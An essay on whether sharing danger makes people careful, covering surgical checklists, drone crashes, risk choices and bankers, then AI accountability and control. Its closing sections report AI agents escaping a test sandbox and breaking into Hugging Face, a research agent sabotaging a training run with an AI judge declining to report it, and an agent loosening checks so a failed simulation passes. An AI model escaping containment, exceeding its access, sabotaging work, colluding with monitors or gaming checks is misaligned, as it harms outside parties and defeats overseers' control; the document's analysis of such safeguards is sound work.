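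Another explanation is that many teams in Ontario were not really using the checklist. A team can tick every box without checking anything. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* reports that Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health, who wrote an editorial on the study, doubted hospitals' claims of almost complete compliance. However, Patient Safety Solutions' *What’s New in the Patient Safety World* notes that the 2009 hospitals improved without following every item, which leaves open whether the list itself helped or introducing it changed how people worked together.

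Intensive care offers stronger support for procedure. Peter Pronovost, an American doctor, led a programme to stop bloodstream infections from catheters, the tubes that staff insert into large veins. It combined a short list of hygiene steps with regular reports to each unit on its infections, and staff could stop a colleague who skipped a step. According to The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?*, the average rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 days of catheter use to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. This was also a before-and-after comparison, but the fall was large and it lasted. The doctors' own risk of infection from their patients' catheters was no greater at the end than at the beginning.

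Procedures can make patients safer even when nobody treating them shares the danger, but just writing a procedure down and requiring it may achieve almost nothing. Accountability seems to matter at least as much as the procedure itself.

The overall death rate in surgery cannot show whether surgeons are as careful as pilots, because many patients are already seriously ill. A fairer comparison might be with a planned treatment that is routine but dangerous if done wrongly, such as radiotherapy. In a letter responding to *Have we gone too far in translating ideas from aviation*, a debate in the medical journal BMJ, a reader claims that radiotherapy has matched the safety of airlines. Radiotherapy staff leave the room before they switch on the beam, so this would be a striking example of safety without shared danger, but one letter is weak evidence for it.

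### What surgeons and pilots believe about mistakes

People who accept that they could make a mistake find it easier to follow a procedure. *Error, stress, and teamwork in medicine and aviation* (Sexton, Thomas and Helmreich, 2000) compared survey answers from 1,033 doctors and nurses in operating theatres and intensive care units in five countries with those of more than 30,000 airline cockpit crew.

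Pilots were much more willing than senior surgeons to admit their limits. Only 26% of pilots denied that tiredness affected their performance, compared with 70% of senior surgeons. Among pilots, 97% rejected the idea that senior team members should not be open to input from junior ones, compared with 55% of senior surgeons. A third of intensive care staff did not acknowledge making errors, and more than half found mistakes hard to discuss.

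Something besides bodily danger must be shaping these attitudes to tiredness. The difference between pilots and surgeons looks like good evidence for shared danger, because a pilot who overrates his alertness may die and a surgeon who does so is not at risk himself. But senior anaesthetists work in the same operating theatres as surgeons and share no more of the patient's danger, and only 47% of them denied the effects of tiredness. The gap between surgeons and anaesthetists is 23 percentage points, slightly bigger than the 21-point gap between anaesthetists and pilots.

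Intensive care staff provide similar evidence. Of those surveyed, 94% rejected steep hierarchies, very close to the share of pilots, although the staff do not face their patients' danger. The survey recorded what people told researchers, which may differ from what they do at work. It was also conducted only once, after airlines had spent years training crews to speak up and expect errors, so it cannot separate the effect of danger from that of the training.

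### Did pilots accept the rules because they could die?

A defender of shared danger can accept that procedures do the most to make people careful and still argue that people adopt them because of danger. Pilots took up checklists and incident reporting long before surgeons did, perhaps because pilots can die from their own mistakes. If so, taking the pilot off the aircraft might do no harm at first, while the old habits last, but then slowly weaken the procedures.

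The timing fits, since American military pilots began using written checklists after a prototype bomber crashed in 1935, more than 70 years before the surgical checklist. The survey also fits, since pilots were the most willing to admit the effects of tiredness. A reporting system probably works better if the people who report hazards may face them on their next flight. Ontario's disappointing results suggest that it can matter a lot whether staff believe in a procedure.

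But there is another explanation for the difference in timing. Helmreich observes in *On error management* (2000) that aircraft accidents are rare and highly visible and often kill many people, so they lead to exhaustive investigations, public reports and remedies. Medical errors usually harm one patient at a time and attract little publicity. This scrutiny would push airlines towards strict procedures even if pilots flew remotely, because crashes would still kill passengers and be investigated.

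Private pilots help test the two explanations, because they can die of their mistakes but their accidents attract much less attention than airline accidents. If fear of death were enough to make people adopt strict procedures, private flying should resemble airline flying without being forced to. It does not, although cost is part of the reason, since few private pilots could afford a second pilot on every flight. Submarine crews also faced death for decades, but the Navy introduced its SUBSAFE safety program only after a disaster, a court of inquiry and pressure from Congress.

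Incident reporting also relied on more than pilots' fear of death. American pilots can report their mistakes confidentially to a system that NASA has run since 1976, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if they report promptly. Presumably the FAA would not have needed to offer this if the wish to stay alive had been enough to make pilots report their mistakes.

The reply may still be partly right, because pilots' own danger could have made them more willing to follow the rules that investigators and regulators wrote. Neither the timing nor the survey rules that out. But comparing whole occupations will always mix the effect of danger with the effects of training, law and publicity. A better test would compare the same person's decisions when the risk is their own and when it is someone else's, as researchers have done with doctors choosing treatments for themselves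 and for patients.

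## Are people more careful when their own body is at risk? The evidence

Nobody can run the ideal test, which would take people doing the same job and put half of them in real danger. Researchers have instead studied people whose exposure to danger changed for some other reason, or asked people to imagine such a change. The evidence is patchy, and some of the best-known claims have less support than their frequent repetition suggests.

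### Why drones crash so often

Drone pilots do much the same work as pilots on board but cannot die in a crash, and drones crash far more often. According to Hobbs, in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, the US Army reported 49.3 accidents per 100,000 flying hours for its drones and 4.4 for its crewed aircraft. In 2015 the US Air Force lost its MQ-9s, a type of large drone, at a rate of 4.0 per 100,000 hours, compared with 0.41 for its crewed aircraft. In both cases the rate for drones was about ten times the rate for crewed aircraft.

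Shared danger would be a very powerful safeguard if that gap arose because drone operators don't have to fear for their lives, but other differences between drones and crewed aircraft could also explain the gap.

Hobbs attributes part of the gap to the first drones' uncertified components and lack of back-up systems. Designers had also paid little attention to the pilot's controls. One pilot told researchers that he had shut down the engine while trying to lower the landing gear, because the two switches were next to each other and he was in a hurry. A pilot on board would have been just as likely to press the wrong switch, and fear might have made him hurry more.

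Remote pilots also work with a delay. A command takes about a tenth of a second to reach the aircraft from a nearby antenna, and the picture showing its effect takes about as long to come back. Over a satellite link, the round trip can take more than a second. An aircraft flying at 100 knots covers about 50 metres in a second, so a pilot correcting its path close to the ground is reacting to where it used to be.

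Drone pilots also lose the physical sensations of flying. Merlin, in *Human Factors in Accidents Involving Remotely Piloted Aircraft*, quotes a pilot who felt he had lost "four of [his] five senses". Hobbs mentions a pilot who apparently did not know that his aircraft was upside down shortly before it crashed. Another pilot had a stuck throttle and noticed only when the aircraft had climbed 300 feet past the height he had set. He said he would have felt it fail to level off if he had been on board.

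These explanations fit how the accident rate has changed. In the early 2000s, some military drones had accident rates 30 to 300 times that of private flying. Hobbs describes the 2015 figure for the MQ-9 as a significant improvement on earlier years. Its pilots were no closer to the danger in 2015 than before, so the improvement must have come from something else.

Some drone crashes are not caused by carelessness. A pilot on board tries to save the aircraft because he and his passengers are in it, but when nobody is on board, the right decision in an emergency may be to crash it on empty ground. Before flying a drone over wildfires in the western United States in 2007, NASA picked out more than 280 places where it could come down if the engine failed. The planners, who were in no danger themselves, did this to protect people on the ground.

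Mishap studies cannot settle the matter either, because "human factors" includes bad displays, poor training and tiredness as well as recklessness. Merlin attributes between 21% and 68% of drone mishaps to human factors, depending on the aircraft. In one survey he cites of 66 Predator drone pilots, nearly half were tired enough to do their jobs worse, and 40% thought there was a moderate to high chance that they would fall asleep at their stations. Perhaps some of them would have stayed awake more easily in an aircraft that could kill them, but long, dull shifts in a comfortable room would tire anyone.

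Remote pilots can be frightened too, even though their own lives are not at risk. Merlin quotes a description of one who panicked, pressed the wrong button and lost a $7 million aircraft.

### What happens when remote pilots feel the motion

Joslin says that accident reports show remote pilots with a "somewhat laissez-faire and disconnected attitude", which has led them into needlessly risky manoeuvres. This claim is more specific than the accident rates can support. As evidence, he cites three transcripts of US military drone crashes. In one, the pilot complains that the aircraft is climbing like a pig, then says, "Okay, interesting. We are falling out of the sky."

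Few people would say that from inside the aircraft. But the remark shows only how the pilot felt about a crash he could no longer prevent, not that he had flown carelessly beforehand. We also can't learn from three transcripts, chosen because they are striking, how often remote pilots talk like this or whether those who do have more accidents.

Joslin's second claim is that remote pilots fly less aggressively when a simulator lets them feel the aircraft's motion, which he calls a sensation of shared fate. He refers to numerous studies without naming them. The idea is older than his claim. *Guest Editorial for the Special Volume On Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)* (Valavanis, Oh and Piegl, 2008) introduced a collection that includes a paper by James Hing and Paul Oh, engineers at Drexel University. Cognitive psychologists had suggested to Hing and Oh that operators on the ground fly too aggressively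 because they do not share the aircraft's fate. So they built a cockpit on a moving platform that would tilt and turn with a real drone.

Hing and Oh presented shared fate as a hypothesis. They had tested whether the platform could follow a drone's movements and whether its controls could steer one, but they had not yet tested pilots for risk-taking. A later Drexel thesis, *Mixed-reality for unmanned aerial vehicle operations in near earth environments*, describes experiments with people, but these tested the effect of camera view rather than shared fate. Pilots did better with a view from behind the aircraft than with one from its nose.

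*Visual-Vestibular Feedback for Enhanced Situational Awareness in Teleoperation of UAVs*, by Robuffo Giordano, Deusch and colleagues, appears to be the first study to measure how felt motion changes remote piloting. They recruited 16 novices, four of whom could not do the task. The other 12 sat in a cabin on the end of a large robot arm and steered a four-rotor drone, about half a metre across, to a target. They had to hold it there to within a few centimetres for three seconds. Each person tried this 27 times with a real drone and 27 times with a simulated one.

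In a third of the trials, participants had only a screen. In another third, the cabin tilted with the drone, and the tilt was exaggerated threefold so that they could feel it. In the rest, the cabin pushed them towards the target regardless of what the drone was doing. The researchers measured how far people moved the control stick on average.

| | Screen only | Push towards target | Tilt with the drone |
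|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated drone, average stick movement | 0.110 | 0.109 | 0.085 |
| Real drone, average stick movement | 0.151 | 0.147 | 0.131 |
| Simulated drone, seconds to finish | 45 | 67 | 60 |
| Real drone, seconds to finish | 67 | 72 | 68 |

When the cabin tilted with the drone, people moved the stick 22% less in the simulation and 13% less with the real drone. They were noticeably slower in the simulation and no faster with the real drone. They flew more gently, as Joslin says, but the task was hovering in a hall with software to keep the drone off the walls.

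The experiment does not show that fear made people fly more gently, because the cabin was equally safe whether it moved or not. Robuffo Giordano and colleagues call the gentler flying "shared fate", but they explain it by better awareness of what the drone was doing. The push towards the target also moved people's bodies but did not make them gentler, which suggests that information about the drone's tilt was what mattered. People may also have disliked being tipped about by their own clumsy steering, though that discomfort would be much milder than the prospect of death.

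Flying well sometimes means moving the stick more. In *Motion feedback improves performance in teleoperating UAVs* (Venrooij, Lächele and colleagues, 2014), people held a simulated aircraft steady in gusts of wind. With motion feedback they performed better and moved the stick more, because they felt each gust and could correct for it. This result and the gentler flying in the other experiment both make sense if motion works by giving people information about what the aircraft is doing, but they are hard to explain together if it works by making people feel at risk and therefore cautious.

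The phrase "shared fate" has come to cover both the fear of dying in a crash and the physical feel of the aircraft. A moving seat can restore that feel without changing the fear. The experiments support using one, but they provide very little evidence about fear.

Later writers have repeated the claim about fear. *Human Factors, Competencies, and System Interaction in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* (2026), a review by researchers at UNSW Canberra in Australia, states that pilots who do not share the drone's fate may fly it more aggressively. For this it cites *Unmanned aerial systems (UAS) operators’ accuracy and confidence of decisions* (2017), by Wheatcroft, Jump and colleagues. In their experiment, 60 people supervised a simulated cargo flight from Liverpool to Blackpool and made 21 decisions along the way. They included professional pilots, private pilots, video game players and people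 with no experience of flying or gaming. Participants became less accurate and less confident as the decisions became more dangerous for the aircraft. Everyone supervised the flight from the ground, so the experiment could not show how they would have decided on board.

Hobbs was more cautious, writing that research was still needed on whether the lack of shared fate affects remote pilots' decisions. The experiments described here do not answer that question.

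### Doctors choosing for themselves and for patients

Studies of doctors allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers can give similar doctors the same choice and change only who will live with the result. For *Physicians Recommend Different Treatments for Patients Than They Would Choose for Themselves*, Ubel, Angott and Zikmund-Fisher (2011) wrote to American primary care doctors and randomly assigned each to imagine either being the patient or advising one.

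One group of 242 doctors considered two operations for colon cancer. Both cured 80% of patients without complications. With the first, the other 20% died. With the second, 16% died and 4% survived with a serious complication, such as a colostomy, in which the bowel empties into a bag through an opening in the abdomen. Of the doctors choosing for themselves, 37.8% chose the operation with more deaths, while 24.5% of those advising a patient recommended it.

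Another 698 doctors considered a treatment that lowered the risk of death from a dangerous strain of flu but could itself do serious harm. 62.9% would have gone without it themselves, accepting the higher risk of death, while 48.5% recommended that patients do so.

In both cases the doctors were about 14 percentage points more willing to risk death when the life was their own. If being careful means keeping people alive, the argument for shared danger would lead us to expect the opposite. The doctors were not being reckless, though, since some people would rather run a slightly higher risk of dying than live with a colostomy. Ubel and his colleagues concluded that making a recommendation changes how doctors think about the choice. People may pay more attention to death rates when advising someone else, and be more put off by the complications when they imagine their own body.

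That weakens the argument for shared fate in a way accident statistics would not show. A person who shares the danger will protect others only as far as he wants the same things they do. Flying is an easy case because passengers and pilots usually both want to arrive alive. But a pilot who enjoys flying close to storms may take risks his passengers don't want, even though he shares the danger.

The study is also limited because none of the doctors was ill. They were predicting their own choices, and a real diagnosis might have led them to choose differently.

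Many other researchers have compared choices people make for themselves with choices they make for others, often using gambles with small sums of money. *Decision making for others involving risk* (Polman and Wu, 2020) combined 128 results from 71 papers and found that, on average, people took slightly more risk for others than for themselves. The difference was 0.105 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's choices vary), and statisticians usually call a difference of 0.2 small. If half of a group would take a risky option for themselves, an effect of this size means that about 54% would take it for someone else.

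This effect runs in the direction that supporters of shared danger expect, but it is tiny. It is also an average over very different situations, and it can reverse when a choice involves more than one kind of harm, as it did among the doctors. We can learn little from it about catastrophes, since no laboratory could expose participants to one.

### Seat belts and the spike on the steering wheel

Drivers allow a test from the other side. If danger makes people careful, then making drivers safer should make them more careless.

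The economist Peltzman (1975) argued that drivers had responded to safer cars by driving faster or paying less attention. From the mid-1960s the American government required car makers to fit safety devices such as seat belts and steering columns that collapse in a crash. Engineering studies implied that there would have been 20% more road deaths without these devices. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*, Peltzman compared actual deaths with the number he would have expected from earlier trends, and concluded that the devices had saved no lives overall. His figures over time suggested that fewer people died inside cars, but that more pedestrians died and there were more non-fatal accidents.

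Economists often explain the idea with a thought experiment, usually credited to Gordon Tullock. Suppose the government wanted people to drive carefully, so it removed seat belts and fixed a long steel spike to the middle of every steering wheel, pointing at the driver's chest. Nearly everyone who hears this agrees they would drive more slowly.

They are probably right, but the spike changes much more than a seat belt does. It would turn a minor bump into a likely death, stay in the driver's view for the whole journey, and kill careful drivers whom other people hit. The thought experiment shows that some level of danger would change how people drive, which hardly anyone disputes, but not how much they respond to the ordinary changes in danger that real policies make.

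Later researchers measured that response using the fact that American states began requiring people to wear seat belts at different times. Evans and Graham (1991), in *Risk Reduction or Risk Compensation?*, found mild support for Peltzman's theory, but any extra deaths were fewer than the lives that belts saved. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, had data on how many people in each state wore belts. They found that wearing belts reduced deaths overall and found no significant evidence that it made people drive carelessly, but they estimated that belts saved fewer lives than the government claimed.

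The American road safety agency estimates that a seat belt cuts a front-seat occupant's risk of dying in a car crash by about 45%. A belted driver could therefore have about 1.8 times (1/0.55) as many serious crashes and face the same overall risk of death as before. A driver's belt doesn't protect pedestrians and cyclists, so if crashes had risen that much, these studies would have found a clear increase in their deaths. Drivers may become a little less careful when they are safer, but not nearly enough to cancel the belt's benefit.

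One reason may be that a belt does nothing noticeable until a crash. People seem to respond more when they can feel the protection working. In *Reinforcement Learning for Shared Autonomy Drone Landings* (2022), people landed drones with and without help from software that corrected their steering. As they came to trust the software, they flew faster, descended more steeply and put less effort into finding the landing platform. Some later called themselves "reckless". Their average error grew from 8 to 11 centimetres, and four of the five failed landings with the software came in the last four attempts. Without the software, they improved with practice.

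None of these people was in danger. They took more risk because they thought the landing was more likely to succeed, so this kind of carelessness does not depend on physical danger. It could affect a pilot on board with a good autopilot as easily as one on the ground, although the pilot on board has more reason to stop before taking too much risk.

### Bankers who could lose their wives' money

Taleb and Sandis argue that financial risk can have the same effect as bodily danger, and the evidence for this is stronger. Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, studied bankers in New England between 1867 and 1880, who stood to lose personally if their bank failed. Traditionally, a wife's property came under her husband's control when they married, so his creditors could take it. During the nineteenth century, states passed laws that let married women keep their own property.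 Bankers who had married before such a law could still lose their wives' money if the bank failed, but those who married afterward could not.

Two bankers could work in the same state in the same year with different amounts at risk, depending on when they had married, so the comparison is close to ideal. Banks whose managers had married after a change in the law borrowed more relative to their own capital. They were more likely to break lending rules and to keep renewing bad loans to hide losses, and they lost more capital and deposits in the long depression that began in 1873. The difference was greatest where the wives were wealthy, as we would expect if protecting the money was the cause.

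Wedding dates were not random, so men who married later may differ in other ways, including age. But the law had a larger effect on men with rich wives, which is good evidence of an incentive effect because it is hard to explain otherwise.

Modern bank chiefs seem to show the reverse. In *Bank CEO incentives and the credit crisis*, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011) found no evidence that American banks did better in the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 if their chief executives had more to gain or lose from the share price, and some evidence that they did worse. The chief executives had not sold their shares before the crisis, and many lost very large sums.

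Comparing what each group could lose helps reconcile the two results. Shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, but their gains have no limit. A bank that borrows heavily to make risky loans can therefore be a good bet for its shareholders even if it is a bad one for its depositors and the taxpayer. A chief executive who owns more shares has a larger stake in that bet. The New England bankers could also lose their family's property, which made failure much worse for them, and this was the part of the loss that the law changed.

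The chief executives kept their own shares, which suggests they did not understand how dangerous their loans were. Stockton Rush likewise boarded the Titan submersible.

Bankers are also better placed than pilots to take the hidden risks that worry Taleb and Sandis. A pilot gains very little by flying into a storm, and the passengers notice the danger.

### Crews and passengers in shipwrecks

People who share a danger with others do not necessarily protect them from it. Elinder and Erixson (2012), in *Gender, social norms, and survival in maritime disasters*, collected records of 18 shipwrecks over three centuries, involving more than 15,000 people. By tradition the crew should help the passengers first and the captain should leave last, but 61% of crew members and 44% of captains survived, compared with 37% of male passengers, 27% of women and 15% of children. Elinder and Erixson concluded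 that "every man for himself" described most of these disasters better than "women and children first".

The crews had other advantages, since they knew the ship, were often on deck or near the boats, and were mostly fit men of working age. So the survival rates don't prove that sailors pushed passengers aside, but they do show that sharing the danger did not make crews put all their effort into saving passengers. Orders seem to have mattered more, since women did better when the captain ordered that they go first.

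Everyone on a ship wants to avoid hitting a rock, but once the ship is sinking, the interests of crew and passengers conflict, because a lifeboat seat taken by a sailor can't go to a passenger. In 2012, the captain of the Costa Concordia sailed the cruise ship too close to an Italian island, even though he was on board himself. After it struck a rock, he left before all the passengers were off. Thirty-two people died.

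Airliners mostly avoid the second problem because nobody can leave in mid-air. The pilot has to land the aircraft to survive, which saves the passengers too. This makes flying an unusually good case for shared danger, so evidence from airliners may not transfer well to settings where the person in control can escape without the others.

### How large the effect seems to be

The size of the effect depends heavily on how much the person gains from taking the risk and whether anyone else can see it. Bankers who could profit quickly, hide the danger and escape part of the loss ran their banks differently when the amount they stood to lose changed. Drivers who were much better protected but gained nothing else changed their behaviour so little that researchers disagree about whether it changed at all. People's choices for others differ from their choices for themselves by about a tenth of a standard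 deviation, and are sometimes more protective.

For remote pilots, the only measured effects are those of sensation, and they are modest. Novices moved a control stick 13% to 22% less. Nobody has measured the effect of fear on its own. It could be real but far too small to explain a tenfold difference in accident rates, since better machines removed much of that difference without putting any pilot in danger.

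If the pilot's own danger matters, it probably matters least while he is handling the aircraft, when he is busy and has nothing to gain by doing it badly. It is more likely to matter beforehand, when he decides whether to take off in doubtful weather or whether to skip an inspection to leave on time. He then has time to weigh the risk, something to gain from accepting it, and often nobody watching. Researchers could test this fairly easily by giving experienced pilots the same forecasts and deadlines, and telling half of them that they would be flying the aircraft remotely from the ground.

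## The case that people must carry the risk an AI agent cannot

A remote pilot cannot die in a crash she causes, but she can lose her licence, her income and her colleagues' respect. An AI agent has none of these to lose, so some philosophers and engineers conclude that nobody should trust it the way they trust a pilot, even a remote one. They would still let agents do some dangerous work, as long as the risk falls on people whom it can hurt and whom the victims can identify.

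### Why blame works on people

*Find the Gap* (Vallor and Vierkant, 2024) starts from a puzzle that the philosopher Andreas Matthias described twenty years earlier. A machine that learns can perform well overall and still do something its designers could not have predicted. It seems unfair to blame the designers for a harm they could not foresee or prevent, but it also seems wrong to blame nobody. Some philosophers answer that the people who chose an unpredictable machine deserve blame for choosing it. Others reply that refusing to use such machines would mean giving up real benefits, especially if the machines cause less harm on average than people do.

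Most writers attribute this puzzle to a lack of knowledge and control. Vallor and Vierkant of the University of Edinburgh disagree, because people lack knowledge and control too. Psychologists have reported that hunger, tiredness and unconscious stereotypes affect people's choices, and that people who explain a choice often make up the reason. Researchers dispute some of these findings, but the argument doesn't need all of them. A doctor who misreads a patient's symptoms may have no idea why she did, but everyone still knows that she has to answer for it.

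Vallor and Vierkant take their explanation from philosophers such as Victoria McGeer and Manuel Vargas, who think that blame works mainly by improving people. On this account, being responsible is a skill that people have to keep up, like mountain biking. The patient's distress may make the doctor humbler about her guesses, so she asks a colleague to check next time. This can work even if she never understands her original mistake, but only if other people's anger can hurt her.

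This argument depends on people being exposed to shame, exclusion and professional loss, and surgeons and remote pilots have plenty of that exposure. It therefore gives passengers no reason to insist on a pilot who would die with them.

### What blame cannot reach

Software cannot feel shame, and Vallor and Vierkant think that blame often fails to reach the people behind the software too. They imagine a patient who sends his test results to an automated system and receives a wrong diagnosis that leaves him permanently disabled. Engineers and data scientists maintain the system, and a medical professional checks samples of its output, but none of them has met him. He does not know whose job it is to answer him, and they may not know either.

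If a single doctor had invented, built and deployed the system, she would clearly have to answer for the error, even if she understood the system no better than the team did. Vallor and Vierkant infer that the trouble comes from dividing the work among many people. They call the result the vulnerability gap, meaning the imbalance between people an AI system can hurt and the system itself, which blame or loss cannot hurt. They accept that big companies and bureaucracies had this problem long before AI, but they think AI is making it worse by taking over parts of jobs that one person used to do from start to finish.

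Another philosopher, Dane Leigh Gogoshin, thinks it would be enough for a machine to follow moral norms reliably, which engineers could train it to do. Vallor and Vierkant object that blame is supposed to produce people who understand moral reasons, and that a machine's good behaviour depends entirely on its designers' understanding.

A passenger who only wants to arrive alive might side with Gogoshin. Vallor and Vierkant allow that something else might replace blame as a motive for good behaviour, but say that people would still need to answer to one another for the sake of trust and care. Correcting a model's weights also improves more than a patient's anger at one doctor does, because the correction applies to every copy of the model. But somebody has to hear about the failure and have a reason to correct it, which may not happen when nobody is answerable to the victims.

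### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It had made the models less likely to refuse such work and was relying on an isolated test environment to keep them away from real targets. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' AI models and data. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

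The people who had no say in the test suffered first. Hugging Face confirmed that the agents had gained access to five sets of customer data, according to the Vietnamese news report *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* in Sài Gòn Giải Phóng. The company also had to reconstruct about 17,600 separate actions to work out what the agents had done. Its chief executive decided not to sue and instead asked for $100 million worth of computing power and the release of complete records of the agents' activity, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*.

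The agents had no job, money or reputation to lose, but OpenAI later faced consequences. Two state attorneys general subpoenaed it, and members of a US Senate subcommittee demanded answers. A non-profit group sued it in September, and California sued it in November. According to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*, OpenAI says it has slowed its development and held back a model that did not meet its safety standards.

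According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" and said it showed that agents can take dangerous actions that no human directed. In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) agrees that nobody directed each step, but he points out that people had set the task, weakened the refusals and chosen the containment. On the available evidence, he says, the agents kept pursuing their objective after the containment failed.

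### Why predicting a consequence is not bearing it

DeBardeleben, a researcher at Los Alamos National Laboratory, uses the term "accountability asymmetry" for a mismatch between human operators and AI agents. An operator who makes a bad decision may damage her own future, but the consequences of an agent's bad decision fall on the people and institutions around it. He distinguishes four safeguards that people often treat as interchangeable. The table applies them to the break-in.

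| Safeguard | What it acts on | What happened at Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment (training a model to behave as people intend) | The model's behaviour | The agents pursued their task into another company's systems |
| Accountability | The person who acts | No person chose the individual steps |
| Liability | The company | Legal action began after the damage |
| Structural trust (limits, approvals and records around an agent) | The setting in which the agent works | The barrier failed, and OpenAI did not stop the agents in time |

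DeBardeleben argues that a well-trained model's ability to foresee the harm it would do does not remove the need for accountability. In DeBardeleben's example, an agent has to rescue a failed physics simulation. It could make the program finish by loosening the limits on numerical error, or by dropping a check that would reveal a mistake. A scientist who did this would know that it might ruin her career. The agent might predict as accurately as she could that the change would hide a fault, and make it anyway because its training rewards finished runs. If the goal is wrong, better prediction could even help it find a less obvious shortcut.

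Even without fear, the scientist might avoid the shortcut because she cares about the truth, and good training might steer a model away from it just as reliably. DeBardeleben does not deny this, and accepts that many AI systems will outperform many people. He objects that if training is the only safeguard, nothing stops the action when it fails.

He wants to divide the work rather than frighten the agent, partly because an agent with a strong interest in its own survival might evade control. One component proposes a change, and another examines it using the underlying evidence. Sensitive changes need separate approval, and the agent that carries them out works in a restricted environment. Later, an auditor looks for gradual trends that no single decision would reveal, such as an agent steadily acquiring more access. An agent that only summarises records needs much lighter controls than one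 that can alter them. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme for submarines follows a similar principle.

The reviewers have to be different enough to catch different mistakes. If each of two reviewers misses one harmful action in ten, and they err for unrelated reasons, about one in a hundred will get past both. As many as one in ten could still get through if the reviewers are copies of the same model reading the same misleading record. DeBardeleben cites a simulation by the AI company Anthropic in which a research agent sabotaged a training run it opposed, and an AI judge declined to report the sabotage because the judge shared the agent's objection.

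### Who can vouch for a machine

Reviewers often have to rely on an agent's reports, such as a report that it has finished an inspection. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that such a report is not testimony. Following the philosopher Robert Brandom, they hold that asserting something means taking responsibility for it, which includes being ready to defend it and to suffer criticism if it is wrong. On this view, a machine that cannot be responsible for anything cannot assert anything.

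Brandom compares a person with a parrot that squawks "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. If the parrot is reliable, a listener can conclude that something red is nearby, much as she might rely on a light sensor. But she is responsible for her judgement that the parrot is reliable. Sparrow and Flenady say that an AI's output is likewise worthless as evidence unless a person vouches for it.

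They do let a machine's excellent record count, so "worthless" is less sweeping than it sounds. The person who vouches for the machine does not need a full explanation of how it works. It may be enough that she has watched it perform reliably over time and that her peers trust her judgement. But, as with the financial schemes Taleb and Sandis describe, someone who vouches for an agent after 10,000 harmless actions may still know very little about the one that causes harm.

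A parachute rigger vouches for his work by jumping with a parachute he packed. Someone who vouches for an AI agent could stake her professional standing or money, which would give her a reason to investigate the agent first. But Sparrow and Flenady warn that it can be unjust to hold people to claims they never made or could not have checked.

### How liability and insurance could move the risk

DeBardeleben says that liability may punish a company after an accident, but that it does not explain what keeps an agent from taking the shortcut beforehand. That is true of the agent's individual actions, but people make the riskiest decisions earlier, when they choose what an agent may do and how closely to watch it. The threat of liability can influence those choices, much as a pilot's own danger probably matters most before take-off.

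Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $150 million of damage to outsiders, an average of $1.5 million a year. An independent review would cost $400,000 a year and cut the chance to 0.2%, reducing the average damage to $300,000. The review would benefit society overall, because it would prevent an average of $1.2 million of damage a year. The company that runs the agent would gain from the review only if it expected to pay for more than a third of the damage.

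If victims traced the harm and won in court only a quarter of the time, the review would save the company $300,000 on average, so it would not be worth buying. A company with only $30 million would not buy it even if victims always won, because bankruptcy would limit its loss to that amount.

A legal requirement to insure the full $150 million would solve the bankruptcy problem. The insurer would have to charge at least $1.5 million a year without the review and could charge as little as $300,000 with it, so the company would have a reason to pay for the review before any accident. This works only if the insurer can check that the review is real. Otherwise it has to charge careful and careless companies the same, and insurance makes the moral hazard worse.

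AI agents are also harder to insure than drivers, because copies of one model share the same faults. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will very rarely see more than 20. If all the businesses use the same model and one shared fault causes the losses, the insurer will usually see no claims, but about once in a century it will have to pay $1 billion. The average loss is $10 million a year in both cases, but many insurers could not survive a $1 billion payout.

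Developers, who train models, can reduce the risk by correcting a fault in every copy, and deployers, who put the models to work, can reduce it by limiting each agent's access. If the law put all the liability on one of them, the other would have less reason to be careful. OpenAI was both developer and deployer at the time of the break-in, which makes that case simpler than most. Liability also deters only if it eventually falls on a person, which is why Yampolskiy (2018), in *Human Indignity*, worries about companies run by an algorithm with no human in control.

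### What the law did in 2026

By mid-November 2026, courts had not decided whether OpenAI was liable for the break-in. The attorneys general and the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology relied on general laws about hacking, unfair competition and public nuisance. The non-profit argued that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents", as Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI says the suit has no merit. Hugging Face is not a party, so the non-profit bases its right to sue on its own costs in dealing with the incident, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*.

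Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred companies from arguing in their defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm. The case may therefore depend largely on whether the court accepts the state's claim that the break-in was "entirely foreseeable" when OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment.

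California wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and impose penalties. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* puts the penalties at $2,500 per violation for each defendant and reports that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named companies, the penalties would total $400,000. If it instead counted each of the 17,600 actions at Hugging Face as a violation by both companies, they would total $88 million. Because $400,000 is a small sum for a large AI company, an order to change its practices might matter more.

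The suit mainly puts companies at risk, though the complaint leaves room to add up to 100 unnamed defendants. Florida is also suing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally, and cited the break-in when it asked a court to forbid new models that lack safety measures approved by an outside party. The New England bankers ran safer banks when their own families' money was at stake, which is some reason to think personal risk of this kind would work better than a fine on the company.

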